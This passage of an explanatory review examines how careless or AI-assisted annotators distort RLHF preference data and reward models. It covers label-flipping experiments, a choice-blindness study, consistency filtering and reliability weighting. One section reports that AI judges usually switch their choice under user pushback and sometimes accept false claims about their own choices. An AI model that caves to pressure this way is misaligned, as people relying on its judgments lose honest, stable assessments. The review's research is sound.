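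People supervised in person may still not understand the question or have a preference, and a few of Jonell and colleagues' lab participants didn't even read the instructions. Someone who wants to spoil the data can pick the worse answer in a lab as easily as at home. Supervision also can't remove the influence of AI outside the room. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that people's spoken language has changed since ChatGPT appeared. Annotators may also have come to like the style of chatbots they use every day, but that is still a human preference, so there is no reason to screen it out.

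A student in Rigotti and colleagues' lab cost about five times as much as a person from Prolific, though some of that difference came from higher stakes in the lab. Discarding the 6% of Prolific respondents who fail the five tests would raise the cost of each remaining person by only about 6%. The main reason to pay for a lab is therefore the AI use that tests can't detect, and nobody knows how common that is in preference data.

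A lab also limits who can take part. Gordon argues that returning to only in-person studies would be "extremely regressive", because their samples are usually less diverse. Stronger online verification can also exclude people. Tchernichovski and Jacoby favour physical evidence such as video or eye tracking, which is harder to fake than typing, but they warn that undocumented workers and political minorities are among those most likely to refuse it. If they did, a dataset meant to represent the public would be missing people whose views are already hard to collect.

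A cheaper option is to supervise only a small reference sample in person, as Zhang and colleagues did for their tests. Researchers could give the same comparisons to supervised and online annotators and count how often each group makes the same choice as a popular chatbot. If people match the chatbot 60% of the time and a fifth of the online labels come from it, the online group will match it 68% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 560 independent judgements from each group. The two groups would have to be similar in other ways, since students might agree with a chatbot more often than other adults do.

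## What does screening do to the reward model trained on the data?

Screening helps a reward model only if the labels it removes would have distorted the scores. Random clicks mostly weaken the scores, but a habit shared by many careless annotators can reverse them.

### Random clicks

Suppose a share p of careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a share e of all choices are random clicks. Half of the random clicks go to A, so A's share of the choices in the data is

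(1 − e)p + e/2

If 80% of careful annotators prefer A and 30% of choices are random, A gets 71% of the choices. The Bradley–Terry formula converts 80% into a score gap of 1.39, but 71% into a gap of 0.90. If screening cut the random share to 5%, the gap would rise to 1.30.

| Careful annotators who prefer A | Share for A with 30% random clicks | True score gap | Estimated score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
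| 55% | 53.5% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 98% | 83.6% | 3.89 | 1.63 |

With enough data, random clicks don't change which answer scores higher, but they shrink large score gaps more than small ones. A serious flaw that leads 98% of careful annotators to reject an answer should lower its score 2.8 times as much as a flaw that leads 80% to reject it. In the noisy data, it lowers the score only 1.8 times as much. A system trained on these scores may accept serious flaws too readily in exchange for small improvements elsewhere.

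Developers who know the random share, perhaps from gold items, can reverse the calculation: subtract 0.15 from 0.71, divide by 0.7, and the result is 0.80 again. The 10% error rate that Christiano and colleagues built into their model works similarly, although they assumed the rate instead of measuring it. But the correction can't restore lost information. When 30% of clicks are random, it takes about twice as many choices to find out which of two closely matched answers people prefer.

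### Shared habits

Now suppose the careless 30% always pick the longer answer. If 60% of careful annotators prefer a short answer A to a long answer B, A gets only 42% of all choices, and the reward model learns to rank B above A. More data doesn't help, because a million choices will still split 42 to 58. The ranking reverses once careless annotators make more than a sixth of the choices. If 80% of careful annotators prefer A, it reverses only above 37.5%.

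Always clicking on the left is less harmful if the software randomises which answer appears there, because it then has the same effect as random clicking. Developers can't randomise the length of the answers in this way.

A worker who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent on repeated items and will pass any gold item whose right answer is the longer one. Gold items therefore need to include some where the shorter answer is right.

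### Reward models trained on reversed labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate. Before training, Wu reversed a randomly chosen share of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 160,800 training comparisons of chatbot answers. The experiment used models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both tested on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels.

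Reversing 10% of labels does as much damage as replacing 20% of them with random clicks, because half of the random clicks match the original label. The accuracy losses below are for the small model.

| Labels reversed | Equivalent share of random clicks | Loss of accuracy on test comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points |

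Accuracy barely changed until a large share of labels were reversed, as the derivation predicts, because random errors shrink the gaps between scores but mostly preserve their order. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner. It halved at 16.3% reversed labels in the small model and 32.6% in the larger one. The formula's prediction for a pair that 80% of people agree on, about 22%, falls between these.

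A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss many careless workers. Statistical tests can detect when as few as 10% of labels are reversed, but they require either a model trained on clean data for comparison or several models trained on the same data, and most developers have neither.

Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing among answers shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and disappeared when 50% were reversed. Yet every model trained on partly reversed labels gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so anyone who saw only those scores would have thought the process was working.

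Random carelessness may produce some of the same bias as a shared habit. In the small model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed, although nobody had added a preference for length. The derivation doesn't predict this because it treats each pair separately, whereas a neural network has to generalise from one pair to others. When the labels contain less information about quality, the network seems to rely more on simple features such as length.

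In another test, Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. He concludes that errors on close pairs are especially harmful. But he reversed all the close pairs, as if annotators consistently preferred the worse answer. An annotator who clicks at random on close pairs will choose the better answer half the time, and a careful one may not do much better.

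These experiments used one dataset, HH-RLHF, and fairly small models. The larger model tolerated about twice as much damage as the smaller one, so companies' reward models, which typically have billions more parameters, may be more robust. The reversals also added to errors already in the dataset.

### Swapping people's choices

Screening assumes that an attentive annotator's choice records a preference. Wu questioned this with an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In the original choice blindness experiment, from 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped some of the photographs before asking them to explain their choices. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

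Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers on Prolific with approval rates of at least 95%. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers taken from HH-RLHF. For half of the choices, a new page then showed only the selected answer and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four of these pages showed the other answer instead, under a heading saying that the participant had selected it.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. In one case, a participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped-in answer said Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

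| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out that this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either answer | 35.5% |

The second row makes the headline figure harder to interpret. In about a third of the trials, people seem to have at least partly remembered their real choice and wrote about it without mentioning the swap. Nine participants who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed that the software was faulty, or not wanted to make trouble over a paid task. Language models did most of the classification, and Wu checked the sorting of reasons by hand.

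The experiment undermines the use of written justifications as a check on preference labels. In a fifth of the swaps, participants wrote specific reasons for an answer they had just rejected, so a plausible reason is weak evidence that the annotator had it in mind when choosing. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are meaningless. A normal platform records the choice before asking for reasons and doesn't swap it, and people can have a real but slight preference and forget a minute later which answer they picked.

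Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Two people would agree that often if each independently picked the more popular answer about two thirds of the time. The low agreement could come from carelessness or from pairs of answers that are about equally good.

### Are AI judges steadier?

Developers could avoid careless annotators by having a language model compare the answers. Wu gave fifteen models 200 comparisons of the same kind. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all since overtaken by newer models. After each model had chosen an answer and explained why, he calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

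Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. This test was much easier than the human one because the model's own reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give their choice without reasons, four of them became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

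Disagreement had a larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. That would be a serious problem in a system where people discuss the labels with the model, but it matters less if the developer asks once and records the choice.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

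Ghafouri and colleagues examined how removing people for inconsistency changes the data. They used PRISM and a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Prolific annotators rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100.

The researchers first used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 19.9% of the pairs of ratings were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure is probably too high. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, ratings differed by more than 15 points about 29% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety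 controls and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request.

The researchers used a different measure to compare annotators. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each person, the researchers then divided how much ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate a prompt. The researchers treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

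According to the paper's summary, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points. The paper's detailed analysis supports smaller effects. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings that averaged 13 points higher than those of the less consistent half, so keeping only the more consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

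The researchers determined verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators at random and taking the majority. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The published figure probably comes from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Filtering out the inconsistent half changed only the first 17, or about 11% of verdicts. Li and colleagues aimed to take 84% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in opinion can change the majority. Filtering would probably change fewer verdicts in a dataset with more clear-cut prompts.

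### Error removed, or a population changed?

Even an 11% change matters if the removed annotators had real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues consider them less reliable and interpret the difference in ratings as evidence that inconsistency lowers harm ratings. But their measure may partly reflect whether people judge a theme as a whole or each request separately. For example, PluriHarms includes a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Someone who considers any question about self-harm dangerous will rate everything in the theme high and get a low ratio. An annotator who judges each request separately may rate this question low and a request for instructions high, and will look inconsistent.

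If the "consistent" annotators were judging by topic, that would also explain their higher ratings, since people who judge by topic give high scores to harmless questions about alarming subjects. In that case, removing the other half of the annotators makes the reward model stricter and more sensitive to topic, without removing carelessness.

Checking the demographics of the remaining pool wouldn't show whether screening had removed many of the people who held one of the opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a filter might leave the demographic mix much as it was. Li and colleagues found that such traits, together with psychological measures, explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, so the pool's opinions could change even if its demographics didn't.

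Researchers could find out more by asking the removed annotators to rate the same prompts again, since people with settled views should give the same ratings both times. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest routinely repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

At that rate, each annotator has to do roughly 200 to 400 items, which is realistic for contractors but not for most crowd workers. Zhang and colleagues report that the median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, which would allow for only a few repeats. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of an annotator's consistency. If the true rate is 68%, as in the three-day repeat test, the measured rate will typically be off by about ten percentage points.

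Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model, but there is some direct evidence on filtering by agreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement between annotators when training a language model to be less toxic. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when the researchers kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, 0.158 when they took the majority vote, and 0.039 when they kept only the items on which everyone agreed. Some of that last result may be due to having less data, since requiring full agreement discards many items. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so the main loss seems to come from discarding information about how divided people were.

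### Estimating reliability instead of excluding people

Instead of admitting some workers and rejecting others, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is and weight their choices accordingly. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do this without gold items. They give each worker a reliability β between −1 and 1, and modify the Bradley–Terry formula:

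P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(s(A) − s(B)))

When two options' scores differ by 1.39, a worker with a β of 1 picks the better option 80% of the time, one with a β of 0.5 picks it 67% of the time, and one with a β of 0 picks at random. A worker with a β of −1 picks the better option 20% of the time, as would someone who deliberately reverses their answers.

The algorithm starts with rough scores and estimates β from how closely each worker's choices follow them. It then recalculates the scores with more weight on reliable workers, and repeats these steps until the numbers settle. The fit provably never gets worse from one round to the next, but the algorithm may not find the best fit overall.

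They tested the method on two crowdsourced datasets whose questions have right answers. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made about 11,800 judgements of which of two passages was harder to read.

| Dataset | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Joint estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 79.01% of pairs in the right order | 79.21% |
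| Reading passages | 68.04% | 69.59% |

The gain on faces is tiny, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already used gold items to remove bad workers. Crowd-BT, an older method that also estimates reliability, did slightly better on the passages (70.02%).

The advantage was larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad workers to the face data. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side and some reversed their answers. As these workers rose to 44% of all workers, the methods that estimate reliability held up best, while ordinary Bradley–Terry got substantially worse. Joint estimation therefore looks most useful when screening has failed, and adds little when it has worked.

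The method also needs many comparisons per item and per worker. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, and each worker made about 61. In simulations with fewer comparisons per worker, all the methods got worse. Chatbot answers usually appear in only one or a few comparisons, so an algorithm can't estimate a separate score for each of them. It would have to estimate worker reliability while training a reward model that generalises across answers, which the researchers leave to future work.

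Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply a related idea to language models, using data in which several people judged each pair. They estimate how often each annotator chooses A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, when it is B, and when it is a tie. In training, they give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree, so an evenly split pair counts about half as much as a unanimous one. They report better results than standard training that treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote.

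These methods assume that there is one underlying preference and that people who depart from it are less reliable. Shejole and colleagues also assume that a worker is equally reliable on every subject, which isn't true of someone who knows chemistry but not law. The method would also fail if most workers shared a habit such as picking the longer answer, because the algorithm would rate longer answers as better and assign low reliability to workers who read the answers before choosing.

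The same problem affects annotators who honestly hold a minority preference. If 70% of annotators always preferred a cautious answer and 30% always preferred a frank one, the algorithm would give the 30% a negative reliability and count each of their votes for a frank answer as evidence against frankness. Excluding these annotators would at least discard their votes instead of reversing them.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates annotators' reliability from how they agree with one another and weights their labels accordingly. It also suggests using groups with unusual weights to identify minority viewpoints, for which a developer could train a separate reward function. In simulations with 7 to 15 artificial users judging robot movements, the weighted labels usually beat a majority vote, especially when error rates varied widely among users. But the method assumes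 that most users share one goal, and the simulations can't show whether it would separate real minorities from careless people who share a habit.

### Should annotators who disagree be screened out?

The cleaning of HelpSteer2 showed that removing disagreement raises measured agreement. This happens even when nobody was careless. In the example of cautious and frank answers, removing the minority would raise agreement between two annotators from 58% to 100%, but the data would then misrepresent what people want.

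*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high agreement scores require researchers to remove divergent annotators or labels, and that this silences minority views. Removal is often the quickest way to raise agreement, but it is not always necessary, because clearer instructions can also help. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students on a graduate course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students per pair. Agreement (weighted kappa) rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when the researchers dropped the roughly 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements.

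The same students also rated each answer separately, and only about a quarter of the items contested in one format were contested in the other, so the disagreement wasn't due only to the pairs themselves. A developer who discards contested pairs is therefore discarding items that might have caused little trouble if the question had been asked in the other format.

Whether this is acceptable depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have: *extension* (standing in for the developers), *evidence* (helping to establish a fact, such as the right medical dose or what a community finds offensive) or *authority* (representing the public).

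Screening by agreement suits extension, and InstructGPT is a clear example. Coyne notes that Ouyang and colleagues openly said they were training the system on their own preferences. They compared candidates' rankings with their own and generally rejected people who agreed less than 75% of the time. A candidate who carefully and consistently applied a different standard would have been unsuitable for that work.

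In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did the opposite when collecting HH-RLHF. They let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and selected them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the system. They banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter out anyone for disagreeing. They hoped that a larger, more varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

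A drawback of that choice was that the researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time, and some of the disagreement was surely due to carelessness. InstructGPT's test had a different drawback, since it favoured people who think like the researchers. Neither project tested the other's method on its own data, so their results can't show which kind of screening gives a better reward model.

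If annotators' judgments are treated as evidence, whether to remove those who disagree depends on the fact in question. When they are checking a dose, agreement among qualified people is a good sign, and a developer can reasonably remove those who are often wrong. When they are reporting what a community finds offensive, the developer wants to know how opinion divides, and removing dissenters would misrepresent that division. If annotators are instead treated as having the authority to decide, removing them for disagreeing with the developers defeats the purpose of consulting them. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch self-defeat.

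He recommends against both gold labels and measures of agreement when annotators represent a public. He is right about gold labels on contested questions, but simple attention checks like those in Community Alignment are compatible with representation, because choosing an off-topic answer doesn't express a minority view.

Even if everyone's labels are kept, the reward model may work better for some people than for others. Some researchers train models to predict each annotator's judgements separately instead of averaging them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models still predict better for people who agree with others, and that having more labels from a person made no significant difference.

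Coyne suggests using a different process for each kind of question. A company could decide on its chatbot's tone itself and hire annotators who apply that decision consistently. It could ask qualified people about doses and a representative group about political controversies. Each group would need different screening, and the company would still have to decide how to weight their scores when they conflict.
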